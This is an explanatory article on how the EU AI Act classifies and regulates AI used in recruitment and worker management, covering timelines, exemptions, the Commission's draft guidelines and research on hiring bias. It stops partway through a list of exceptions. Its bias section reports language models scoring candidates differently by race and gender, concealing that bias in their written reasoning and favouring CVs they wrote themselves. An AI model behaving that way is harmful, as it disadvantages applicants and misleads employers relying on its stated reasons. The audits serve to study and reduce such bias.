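# Hiring and worker-management systems under the EU AI Act, and the case for collaborative governance

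## What does the AI Act regulate, and when do its rules on hiring apply?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, attaches conditions to others and leaves most alone. Most software that employers use to recruit, assess and manage people is in the second group, which the Act calls "high-risk". Firms may sell and use it only if they meet a long list of requirements.

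Those requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. This amending law came into force on 27 July 2026.

### Four levels of risk

The Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both CV rankers and spam filters, so the rules that apply to each depend on how the Act classifies it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk.

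The top level bans nine practices, including social scoring and, most relevant here, emotion recognition in workplaces. The second level covers high-risk systems. The third imposes transparency duties under Article 50. For instance, people talking to a chatbot must be told that it is a machine. The Act leaves everything else, which is most AI, almost unregulated. The levels can overlap. An interview chatbot that scores candidates is high-risk because of the scoring, and it also falls under Article 50 because it converses with people.

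General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are outside this scheme. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and these models by their capabilities.

An AI system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas. The fourth area, employment, includes systems used for recruitment and selection (targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates). It also includes systems used to make decisions on workers' terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on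 the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that the list is exhaustive and that classifying a system as high-risk does not ban it.

### A product-safety law

The Act follows the model of EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys and lifts. The maker checks that the product meets the legal requirements, affixes the CE mark, and may then sell it anywhere in the Union. Public authorities step in afterwards if they find something wrong.

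For a high-risk AI system, the check is called a conformity assessment, and the requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the user, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The articles are abstract, so European standards bodies write harmonised standards that are supposed to turn them into technical specifications. A maker who follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply.

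The product-safety model fits some harms better than others. A laboratory can test a lift's brakes, but a ranking tool's fairness to applicants depends partly on who applies and how recruiters use the ranking. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) notes that features of traditional product-safety regimes remain hard to reconcile with protecting fundamental rights. The Act partly addresses this by putting duties on those who use a system as well as on those who make it.

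### Provider, deployer and affected person

Suppose a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a retailer with 3,000 staff. The firm built the tool on a language model that it licenses from another company. The retailer also uses another program to draw up shifts for its shops.

The software firm is the *provider* of the ranking tool. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The retailer is the *deployer*, because it uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. The people who apply for its jobs, and the staff whose shifts the second program sets, are *affected persons*. They need not be employees in the legal sense, because freelancers, platform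 workers and other self-employed people are also within scope, according to the summary in *Employment Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald of the Commission's draft.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. The retailer would be both if its own IT department had built the ranking tool and put it to use under the retailer's name. The Act also applies outside the Union. It covers providers anywhere in the world who sell into the Union, and providers and deployers abroad if the system's output is used there.

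The company that provides the language model has its own duties under the chapter on general-purpose models. But the software firm, which Punzi and colleagues call the "downstream provider", is responsible for the finished ranking tool. The firm must produce evidence about the tool even though it may be unable to inspect the language model, the tool's most important part.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A language model sold for drafting emails is not an employment system, but a software firm creates one when it packages that model as a way to rank applicants.

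### What hiring software does

Many tools rank applications, as the retailer's does. Punzi and colleagues divide the work into five stages.

1. **Parsing.** Software extracts structured information, such as past jobs, dates and qualifications, from CVs and job descriptions. This is harder than it sounds, since people lay out and phrase their CVs in all sorts of ways.
2. **Representation.** The system converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers. Older methods count and weight words, so a CV that mentions "running a shop" may get little credit towards a post in "retail management". Newer ones, called embeddings, place texts of similar meaning close together.
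3. **Scoring.** The system compares each CV with the job description. A common measure is cosine similarity: for vectors *a* and *b*, it is (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Alternatively, a language model can simply generate a rating.
4. **Shortlisting.** The system sorts applicants by score, and recruiters review the top of the list.
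5. **Final decision.** A human recruiter chooses.

If 400 people apply to the retailer and a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked CVs, a person makes the final choice, but only among those 20. Their ranking has in effect ruled out the other 380 applicants. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, keeping a human in the process does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

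Language models also blur the boundaries between parsing, representation and scoring. The software firm could send a CV and a job description to the licensed model in one request and get a score back, so all three stages would happen inside another company's product. An older word-counting tool is cruder, but anyone can trace why it preferred one CV to another. Punzi and colleagues conclude that moving to a single model substantially complicates the conformity assessment.

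Besides ranking applicants, employers use AI systems to interview them, with mixed results. EURES's *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), an article on the EU's job-mobility portal, describes a jobseeker in Vienna whose automated interviewer kept interrupting and sometimes treated a short pause as the end of an answer. When the jobseeker asked about the company, the system recited the "About Us" page.

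Once people are hired, employers may use software to assign them work, monitor them, evaluate them or discipline them, which researchers call algorithmic management. The retailer's software might build the weekly rota, track how quickly cashiers scan goods, and turn the results into a performance score that managers consult when they decide on promotions or dismissals. Each step can affect the next, so a cashier who scans slowly for a month may be given fewer shifts. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns international businesses that the Commission treats shift-scheduling algorithms as presumptively high-risk, even where they seem routine elsewhere. Whether the retailer's own scheduler is high-risk depends on what information it uses to assign people, because Annex III refers to individual behaviour and personal traits or characteristics.

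### The timetable

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below include the changes that the Digital Omnibus made.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the general provisions, including the duty on AI literacy, apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply, including the Article 50 transparency duties |
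| 2 December 2026 | Additional bans, on AI-generated intimate and child-abuse material, apply |
| **2 December 2027** | **High-risk rules apply to Annex III systems, including those for employment** |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |

The retailer therefore already has a few duties under the Act. It may not use AI to read its workers' emotions from their faces or voices, and it must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate its systems. If applicants deal directly with a chatbot, they must be able to find out that it is one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of recruitment systems, lists this among the rules in effect since August. But the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the main duties of providers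 and deployers. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in the meantime.

Some widely available guidance gives the wrong date. On 27 August 2026, EURES told jobseekers that, "starting 2 August 2026", companies using AI for hiring had to check for bias, keep technical records and ensure human oversight. A day later, The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) repeated the claim. The Official Journal had published the new date a month earlier. Articles from before the Omnibus often give August 2026 too, which was correct at the time.

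### Why the legislature moved the date

The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons for the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a regulation's binding text. Standards, official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready on time. The Parliament and Council argued that keeping the original date would have made it harder to apply the rules effectively and might have raised compliance costs by more than keeping that date could justify.

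Repeated delays support the complaint about standards. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Without standards, a firm can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what the Act's articles require. Working with a bank's compliance and development staff, Punzi and colleagues did this for a recruitment tool and produced 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions.

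Under the amended Article 113, which governs the timetable, the new date is fixed and does not depend on the standards being ready. If the standards are delayed again, the duties will start without them. As a safeguard, the legislature wrote in the recitals that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in due time. People disagree about whether the extra sixteen months harm applicants and workers more than they help firms.

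### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2), as amended, exempts systems from the high-risk rules if they were on the market or in service before those rules start to apply on 2 December 2027. A system loses this exemption if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act's bans apply to exempt systems too.

The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy sold. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that the exemption depends on the date the first unit lawfully reached the EU market or entered service there. If the software firm first sold the ranking tool in March 2026, it could still sell the same version to new customers in 2029 with no conformity assessment. A competitor launching an equivalent tool on 3 December 2027 would have to comply in full.

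The exemption also covers the employer, because Article 111(2) uses the term "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. On that wording, the retailer could keep using the old version without taking on the deployer's high-risk duties, and for a private company the exemption has no end date. But if a system is intended for use by public authorities, such as town councils, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

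The exemption's value to the software firm depends on what counts as a significant change, which neither the article nor the recital defines. Fixing a typing error in the menu surely does not count. Replacing the underlying language model is much harder to classify, because it may change the ranking even though the rest of the product looks the same. If such a replacement does count, tools built on a third party's model may not stay exempt for long, because the firm does not control when its supplier updates or withdraws the model. After a significant change made past the start date, the tool would have to meet all the requirements, including conformity assessment.

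## Why does the Act treat hiring and worker management as high-risk?

*Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a paragraph of the Act's preamble, gives three reasons for treating AI systems used in employment as high-risk. These systems may have an "appreciable impact" on people's career prospects and livelihoods and on workers' rights. They may also perpetuate past discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups, disabled people, or people of particular ethnic origins or sexual orientations. Systems that monitor workers' performance and behaviour may also undermine their rights to data protection and privacy.

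The recital describes only what such systems *may* do and cites no studies. Researchers have since tested some of its claims, and the results are less clear-cut than the recital suggests.

### How a tool could do the harm

The clearest effect is on livelihoods. With the retailer's ranking tool, no one reads 380 of the 400 applications, and scheduling software can cut a person's income without anyone deciding to. The European Commission's help desk for the Act describes a scheduler that ranks workers by factors such as punctuality, customer ratings and how often they turn down shifts. Workers near the bottom may get fewer shifts, lower variable pay and a less predictable week.

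Discrimination is less obvious, because a tool can discriminate without receiving an applicant's sex or ethnicity. Suppose the software firm trains its tool on ten years of the retailer's hiring records, during which managers mostly picked men to run shops. The tool learns which CV features were more common among the applicants who were picked. Some of those features, such as an unbroken work history, are also more common among men. Deleting the names from the CVs doesn't remove them.

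*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that records of recruiters' behaviour also mix up exposure, preference and qualification. If no recruiter opened a CV, the applicant may have been unsuitable, or an earlier system may have ranked the CV too low to be noticed. A tool that learns from such records treats both cases as rejections.

Errors can also occur before any ranking starts. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) considers chatbots that question jobseekers and turn their answers into a list of skills. If the language model favors confident self-presentation, it may record fewer skills for someone who writes cautiously or in a second language. Every later stage uses that shorter list, so even a fair ranking of the lists would be unfair to that person. The paper proposes ways to look for this problem but does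 not measure how common it is.

### The criteria in Article 7

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III if they fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Its second paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, lists eleven criteria for judging that risk. These criteria govern later additions, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 52* explains that the original list rests on the same method and criteria. So it is fair to judge employment against them, even though recital 57 does not go through them one by one.

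| Criterion | How it applies to hiring and managing workers |
|---|---|
| Severity of the harm, and whether it falls on many people or on one group | People can lose income or a career, and discrimination falls on particular groups. Recital 57 gives both reasons. |
| Dependence on the outcome, especially where people cannot reasonably opt out | Someone who objects to the retailer's ranking tool can usually only apply elsewhere. |
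| Imbalance of power or knowledge | The employer knows which tool it uses and what the scores lead to. The applicant rarely does. |
| Reversibility | Article 7 rules out treating harm to fundamental rights as easy to reverse, so a discriminatory rejection counts as hard to undo. |
| Whether a human can override the output | A recruiter can, but only for the CVs that the recruiter looks at. |
| Likely benefits | Faster and possibly better decisions weigh against classification. |
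| Existing law that prevents the harm or offers redress | Equality and data protection law weigh against classification, to the extent that they work. |

Employment does badly on the first four rows, and that is roughly the argument for calling it high-risk. But dependence and unequal power are surely the most distinctive features of working for someone, and recital 57 mentions neither. The drafters used this language elsewhere. In the negotiating texts compared in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), the recital on public benefits describes claimants as "typically dependent" on the benefits, and the recital on policing refers to a "significant degree of power imbalance".

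This affects what one expects the rules to achieve. Better testing will help if the problem with a monitoring system is that it makes mistakes about people, but if the problem is that the employer holds most of the power, a more accurate system may make things worse. For example, a system that timed cashiers perfectly would still leave them with less say over their working day. *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2025) argues that the product-safety approach of the whole law does not adequately address the unequal power between employers and workers.

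### From the White Paper to the final text

The high-risk category is older than the Act's four levels of risk. In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission suggested treating an application as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment scheduler would therefore not count, despite being in healthcare.

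Recruitment fitted this scheme poorly because employers in every sector hire people. The Commission therefore made an exception under which AI used for recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would always be high-risk, whatever the sector. It justified the exception by citing the importance of work to individuals and the body of EU law on equality in employment.

On the second ground, the White Paper treated existing law as a reason for more regulation, whereas Article 7(2) of the Act later made effective existing law a reason to think that a use needs less. The two positions are compatible if equality law prohibits the right conduct but is hard to enforce against software, because rejected applicants cannot see how the tool treated them or anyone else. That seems plausible, but the White Paper did not make this argument.

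Trade unions pushed for a broad category. In July 2020, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data* (2020) called for AI affecting workers' rights and working conditions to count as high-risk in principle. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 met much of this demand. According to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), the Commission also added an explicit mention of self-employed and platform workers, which an earlier leaked draft had lacked. The German union confederation DGB wanted the high-risk label extended to AI that affects employees generally, including in training, and wanted an outside body to assess such systems. The legislature did not adopt either demand in that form.

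The wording changed between the proposal and the 2024 law. AIhub's *The potential update on the protection of workers through the AI Act* (2022) quotes parts of the proposal.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Advertising vacancies | Placing targeted job advertisements |
| Assessing candidates | In the course of interviews or tests | In any setting |
| Terms of work | Only promotion and termination | Also other decisions affecting terms, such as pay |
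| Allocating tasks | Any task allocation | Only allocation by individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics |
| Monitoring and evaluating workers | Included | Included |

The change to task allocation probably matters most in practice. The 2021 wording would have covered a program that fills the retailer's shifts purely by contract hours and availability, but the 2024 wording appears not to. The final Act also exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, which the 2021 proposal did not. The legislature therefore extended the category to more decisions about people while narrowing it for software that merely organises work.

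### Do hiring models discriminate?

The usual way to test a hiring model for bias is to give it the same CV twice, changing only a detail that signals sex or ethnicity, generally the name. Any difference between the two scores is then due to that change.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested CV screening for racial and gender bias in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used more than 500 CVs and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and gave the CVs names that Americans associate with Black or White men or women. Three open embedding models ranked the CVs by their similarity to each job description. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. Black men did worst, and in some comparisons were disadvantaged every time.

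These percentages are the share of statistical tests that favoured a group. They don't measure how far a name moved any one CV, and a small but consistent effect can produce a very high percentage. But a small effect is still enough to matter when the recruiter reads only 20 of 400 CVs and many of the scores are close together.

By 2025 researchers were mostly auditing chat models, which read a CV and write out a score or a decision, and they found a different pattern of bias. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had several widely used models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these gaps could change otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired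 by about one to three percentage points.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models for hiring bias. An instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias in the simplified prompts common in earlier research. But when they added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rate at which models recommended an interview differed between groups by up to 12%. Wherever this bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

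One audit found that chat models marked Black men down, while another found that chat models preferred Black candidates. The studies used different prompts and asked for different outputs, and each could be right about its own set-up. Developers' efforts to train prejudice out of chat models may overshoot in some settings, but neither study establishes this, and the explanation would do little to help a rejected applicant. EU equality law protects men as well as women, so a preference for women can also be discriminatory.

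Karvonen and Marks also found that hiding names was not enough to prevent bias, because models picked up demographic signals from details such as the college a candidate had attended. The reasoning that the models wrote out gave no sign of the bias. The researchers brought the gap below 2.5% in every case, and usually under 1%, by finding the directions in a model's internal activations that track race and gender and neutralising them. A firm can do this only if it has access to the model's internals, which the software firm in the running example probably lacks because it licenses its model from another company.

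Recital 57 does not cover some newer biases. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer CVs that they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the employer's model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. No equality law protects people who write their own CVs, but the harm to their careers is the kind that the legislature had in mind.

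This evidence is limited. The audits of race used American names and categories, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat a Turkish name in Germany or a Roma name in Hungary. The researchers tested models rather than the products that vendors build on them, which may add filters or structured criteria. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested, and because the direction of bias has already varied, guessing how a current model behaves without testing it would be rash.

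The wider literature does not fill these gaps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* coded 40 representative works on recruitment AI and found that none evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together, and none evaluated privacy directly. These findings describe the selected works, not the whole field. According to the review, better predictions on a company's past data also do not show that the company hires better people.

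### Human recruiters and AI interviewers

An employer that stops using its ranking tool goes back to having people read the CVs, and people discriminate too. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (Quillian et al., 2019) combined 97 field experiments in nine countries of Europe and North America, covering more than 200,000 job applications. In these experiments, matched applicants who differ in ethnicity apply for real vacancies, and researchers count who gets callbacks. White natives received more callbacks than non-white natives in every country, from about 25% more in the countries with the least discrimination to nearly twice as many in those with the most. France had the most discrimination, followed by Sweden.

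A gap of one to three percentage points in a model looks less serious beside those figures. The comparison is loose, since a callback from an employer is not the same as a score in an experiment. But it does mean a biased tool could still improve on the recruiters it replaces. The UK government's *AI Barometer Part 3* (2021) noted that technology in recruitment could either perpetuate human biases or help to address them.

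The best evidence of a benefit comes from a study of job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

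The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI would do worse. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those with a choice picked the AI. The transcripts suggest that outcomes improved because the AI drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision.

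This design is far stronger than anything in the audits because it used real applicants and real jobs. But the AI only asked the questions and people made the decisions, so the experiment is no evidence about systems that score or reject applicants themselves. The jobs were also entry-level and high-volume, and the result may not carry over to a hospital hiring a surgeon. Nor do all AI interviewers work this well. The jobseeker in Vienna had one that kept interrupting. Still, these results are evidence against the view that automating part of hiring must make it worse for applicants.

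### One model, many employers

A model that is no more biased than the average recruiter may still do a different kind of harm, because many employers can use the same model.

Suppose well-qualified people each apply for five similar jobs, with a 30% chance of wrongful rejection at each. If five recruiters make their mistakes independently, about two thirds of these applicants are wrongly rejected once or twice, and only about 0.24% (0.3⁵) are wrongly rejected from all five jobs. If all five employers use the same model with the same criteria, it makes the same mistake each time, so 30% are wrongly rejected from every job and 70% from none. The average is 1.5 wrongful rejections per applicant in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on fewer people.

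When people make hiring decisions, discrimination varies between employers, so an applicant who faces it at one company may be treated better at another. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Black-associated names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. If all 108 used the same biased tool, a Black applicant might have nowhere better to apply.

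Real employers fall between the two cases. They write different job descriptions and set different thresholds, and two vendors can build different tools on the same language model. *Picking on the Same Person?* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested how far sharing components makes systems fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. The results for shared underlying models were mixed and depended on how developers adapted the model to each task. The size of the problem in hiring is therefore unknown, and nobody can work it out without knowing which employers use which models.

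A vendor that finds a fault in a shared hiring model can correct it for every customer at once, whereas retraining thousands of recruiters is slow and may not work. But someone has to look for the fault first, and a retailer sees only its own applicants, while an applicant who gets five rejections cannot tell that they share a cause. The vendor's ability to fix faults that others are poorly placed to detect is a better argument for regulating it than any single audit result, and the argument holds even if the tool is no worse than a human.

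### How common is algorithmic management?

For worker management, by contrast, there is plenty of data on how many employers use such software but little on how it affects workers. *AI and digital tools in workplace management and evaluation*, a study of EU law in this area, describes systems already in use for staff appraisal, task distribution and disciplinary procedures as well as recruitment. Cristofolini (2024) likewise describes organisations increasingly relying on AI for decisions throughout employment.

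Anna Milanez, Annikka Lemmens and Carla Ruggiu (2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD study. In the four EU countries, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, an average of 79% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two thirds also had at least one worry, such as unclear accountability when a tool gets something wrong or difficulty following its logic.

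Workers report lower figures. In *OSH Pulse* (2022), a survey of about 27,000 workers by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, about 30% said their organisation used digital technology to allocate tasks, working time or shifts automatically, and 25% said it used such technology to supervise or monitor them. The two surveys are compatible because a firm counts as a user even if it applies only one tool to one department, and workers may not know about software that only their manager sees. Both surveys also include plenty of ordinary software that would not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so neither gives the number of high-risk systems.

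In the EU-OSHA survey, 52% of workers said digital technology set the pace of their work, and 37% said it increased surveillance of them. Only 19% said it reduced their autonomy. These answers cover digital technology in general, including laptops and phones. They also don't separate the effects of the software from those of the job, since a warehouse that tracks its staff closely may have been stressful to work in before it bought the tracker. The figures are consistent with the legislature's concern about privacy, but they are weak evidence that AI causes the harm.

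### The whole field or particular tools?

For tools that score, rank or filter people, the evidence supports the high-risk classification fairly well, though for a different reason than the legislature's. Recital 57 presents the danger as a repetition of historical discrimination. The audits suggest that bias in language models is hard to predict, because it changes direction between models and prompts and sometimes appears only when an employer adds realistic details. No one can tell from history alone which group a given tool will disadvantage, so a high-risk regime should require testing each tool in the setting where employers will use it.

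The favourable results on AI interviewers do not weaken the case for classifying hiring systems as high-risk. High-risk systems remain legal, and a firm with a good one should find it easier to produce the evidence the Act requires. The results are, however, a reason not to read the label as a judgment that a tool is harmful.

The case for classifying monitoring and scheduling systems as high-risk is weaker, because little harm from them has been measured. Their classification rests mostly on how many people they reach, how little choice those people have and what the systems reveal about them. These are legitimate reasons under Article 7(2), which concerns risk and does not require proof of damage. But they concern power and privacy, which testing a product for accuracy only partly addresses.

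In *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act*, Cabral argues that a general test of risk would have lasted better than the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that the list and its fast amendment procedure don't adequately protect individuals' rights or businesses' legal certainty. The criticism has some merit, since a list will always catch a few harmless tools and miss some harmful ones. But under a general test, each vendor would have to judge the risk of its own product, and the audits show how easily a simple check misses a bias that a realistic one finds.

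The Act's list also covers less than the word "employment" suggests. The Commission's help desk says that software that only books interview slots or allocates desks is not high-risk. The Commission can also remove a use from the list if the systems concerned no longer pose a significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. On present evidence, it would struggle to show that any tool that decides whose CV gets read meets these conditions.

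## Which workplace systems are high-risk, which are exempt and which are banned?

A workplace tool can be banned, high-risk, on the high-risk list but exempt, or not on the list at all. Working out which takes up to five questions:

1. Is the tool an AI system? Software that only follows rules its programmers wrote may not be.
2. Does Article 5 ban it?
3. Does its intended purpose match a use in point 4 of Annex III, the entry on employment?
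4. If it does, does one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Does it profile people? If so, no exception can apply.

Point 4 is short, so most of the detail comes from the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that national authorities will start from them, so a firm that departs from them will need to have documented good reasons.

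The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version yet. It first planned to take comments until 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's note. Secure Privacy reports that it then extended the deadline by a month and promised the final text by the end of 2026. Uuk (2026), in the fortnightly *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no final text among the developments up to 24 November. The readings below therefore rely on the draft, and any of them could change. At least one passage of the draft will have to change, because it still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for exempting systems already on the market, and the Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027.

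### Intended purpose

A system's intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its instructions, so the software firm can't avoid the high-risk list by calling its tool a document sorter in the manual while advertising it as a way to find the best applicants. The firm must classify the tool before selling it, even if no customer ever uses it.

Products with many uses are harder to classify. The European Commission considers a provider to intend high-risk uses if it presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule those uses out, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's website shows a recruiter using the product to rank CVs.

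This is a sensible guard against evasion, but it stretches the definition of intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines it as the use the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A court could well decide that hiring is not an intended purpose if the provider never mentions it.

### Recruitment and selection

Point 4(a) covers systems intended for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons" and gives three examples: placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission does not treat the list as complete, because the words "in particular" come before it.

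On this reading, recruitment begins when an employer looks for people, possibly before there is a formal vacancy, and ends when the parties conclude a contract. A tool that searches professional networks for people who fit a recruiter's criteria is therefore high-risk, even if nobody has applied for a job.

"Selection" overlaps with recruitment but also covers self-employed people, whom clients choose without recruiting them in the ordinary sense. One of the European Commission's examples is a website that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers. It is high-risk even though the consumers are not employers in the usual sense. Software that compares bids for a contract falls outside this category if it assesses the proposals rather than the people behind them, though that distinction is probably hard to apply when the bidder works alone.

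Targeted advertisements are on the list because people cannot apply for jobs they never hear about. A system that uses age and professional background to choose which social media users see a vacancy is high-risk, but one that places the advertisement on a nursing website, where any visitor can see it, is not. The Commission also excludes general advertising that promotes the company as a good employer, as long as it does not concern an actual vacancy.

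The Commission reads "analyse and filter" as covering systems that do either, provided the analysis affects who gets through. This includes producing a competence profile that recruiters use for shortlisting, but not converting CVs to a common file format. The Commission reads "evaluate" just as broadly, to include any assessment of suitability, merit or potential.

Tools that candidates run for themselves fall outside point 4(a), even if they affect who gets the job. Examples include programs that rewrite a CV to suit a vacancy and programs that rank vacancies for the user. But a system that an employment agency's caseworkers use to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk because the agency, rather than the jobseeker, controls the result, even though the system may do much the same calculation as a candidate's own ranking program.

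### Managing people at work

Point 4(b) deals with what happens after hiring. The table gives the European Commission's reading of its four parts.

| Part of point 4(b) | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions affecting the terms of the relationship | Pay, working hours, leave and rest, including the refusal of a leave request | Allocating desks, or moving a lunch break within a shift |
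| Promotion and termination | Failing to promote someone, or closing a platform worker's account for good | Deciding who may take an optional course that has no bearing on promotion |
| Allocating tasks by individual behaviour, traits or characteristics | Using punctuality, response times, customer ratings or personality tests | Using stated availability, a forklift permit or distance from the delivery address |
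| Monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour | Counting deliveries per hour, or marking people down for declining shifts | Warning only the worker about a possible mistake, or keeping logs solely because financial law requires them |

The Commission defines a "term" as something so basic that one side might not have agreed to the job without it, which excludes small daily decisions. Not acting also counts as a decision, so a system that leads an employer not to renew a fixed-term contract counts as one used for termination.

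Platform workers are within scope whatever their contractual status. In one of the Commission's examples, an online tutoring platform scores each self-employed tutor on student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, the system suspends the tutor for a month, and if the low ratings continue, it closes the account. The Commission treats the closure as termination because the tutor can no longer work there. In another example, a ride-hailing company's system lowers the pay rate of drivers with poor ratings or slow journeys, and so sets a term of their work.

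The Commission's most debatable reading is of point 4(b), which refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate" workers. The Commission says that doing either is enough, so a program that systematically records how fast cashiers scan would be high-risk even if it did not use the figures to evaluate them. That is not the natural meaning of "and", and a seller of tracking software would have a fair argument against it.

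The Commission is more lenient when managers never see the results. A system that compares a salesperson's figures with the company average is not high-risk if it shows the result only to the salesperson. By analogy, the retailer could show cashiers their own scanning speeds without the system being high-risk, as long as the display was not designed to make them work faster. This gives employers an easy way to avoid the high-risk rules, but managers can't cut anyone's shifts because of figures they never see.

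### The four exceptions

A system that matches point 4 can still escape the high-risk rules under Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. For each, the European Commission gives an example from employment:

1. **It performs a narrow procedural task.** A tool looks up applicants' professional accreditations in an official register and returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed".
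2. **It improves the result of something a person has already finished.** A writing assistant tidies the language of managers' promotion reports without changing the ratings.
3. **It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.** A tool searches anonymised records of completed hiring rounds for signs of bias.
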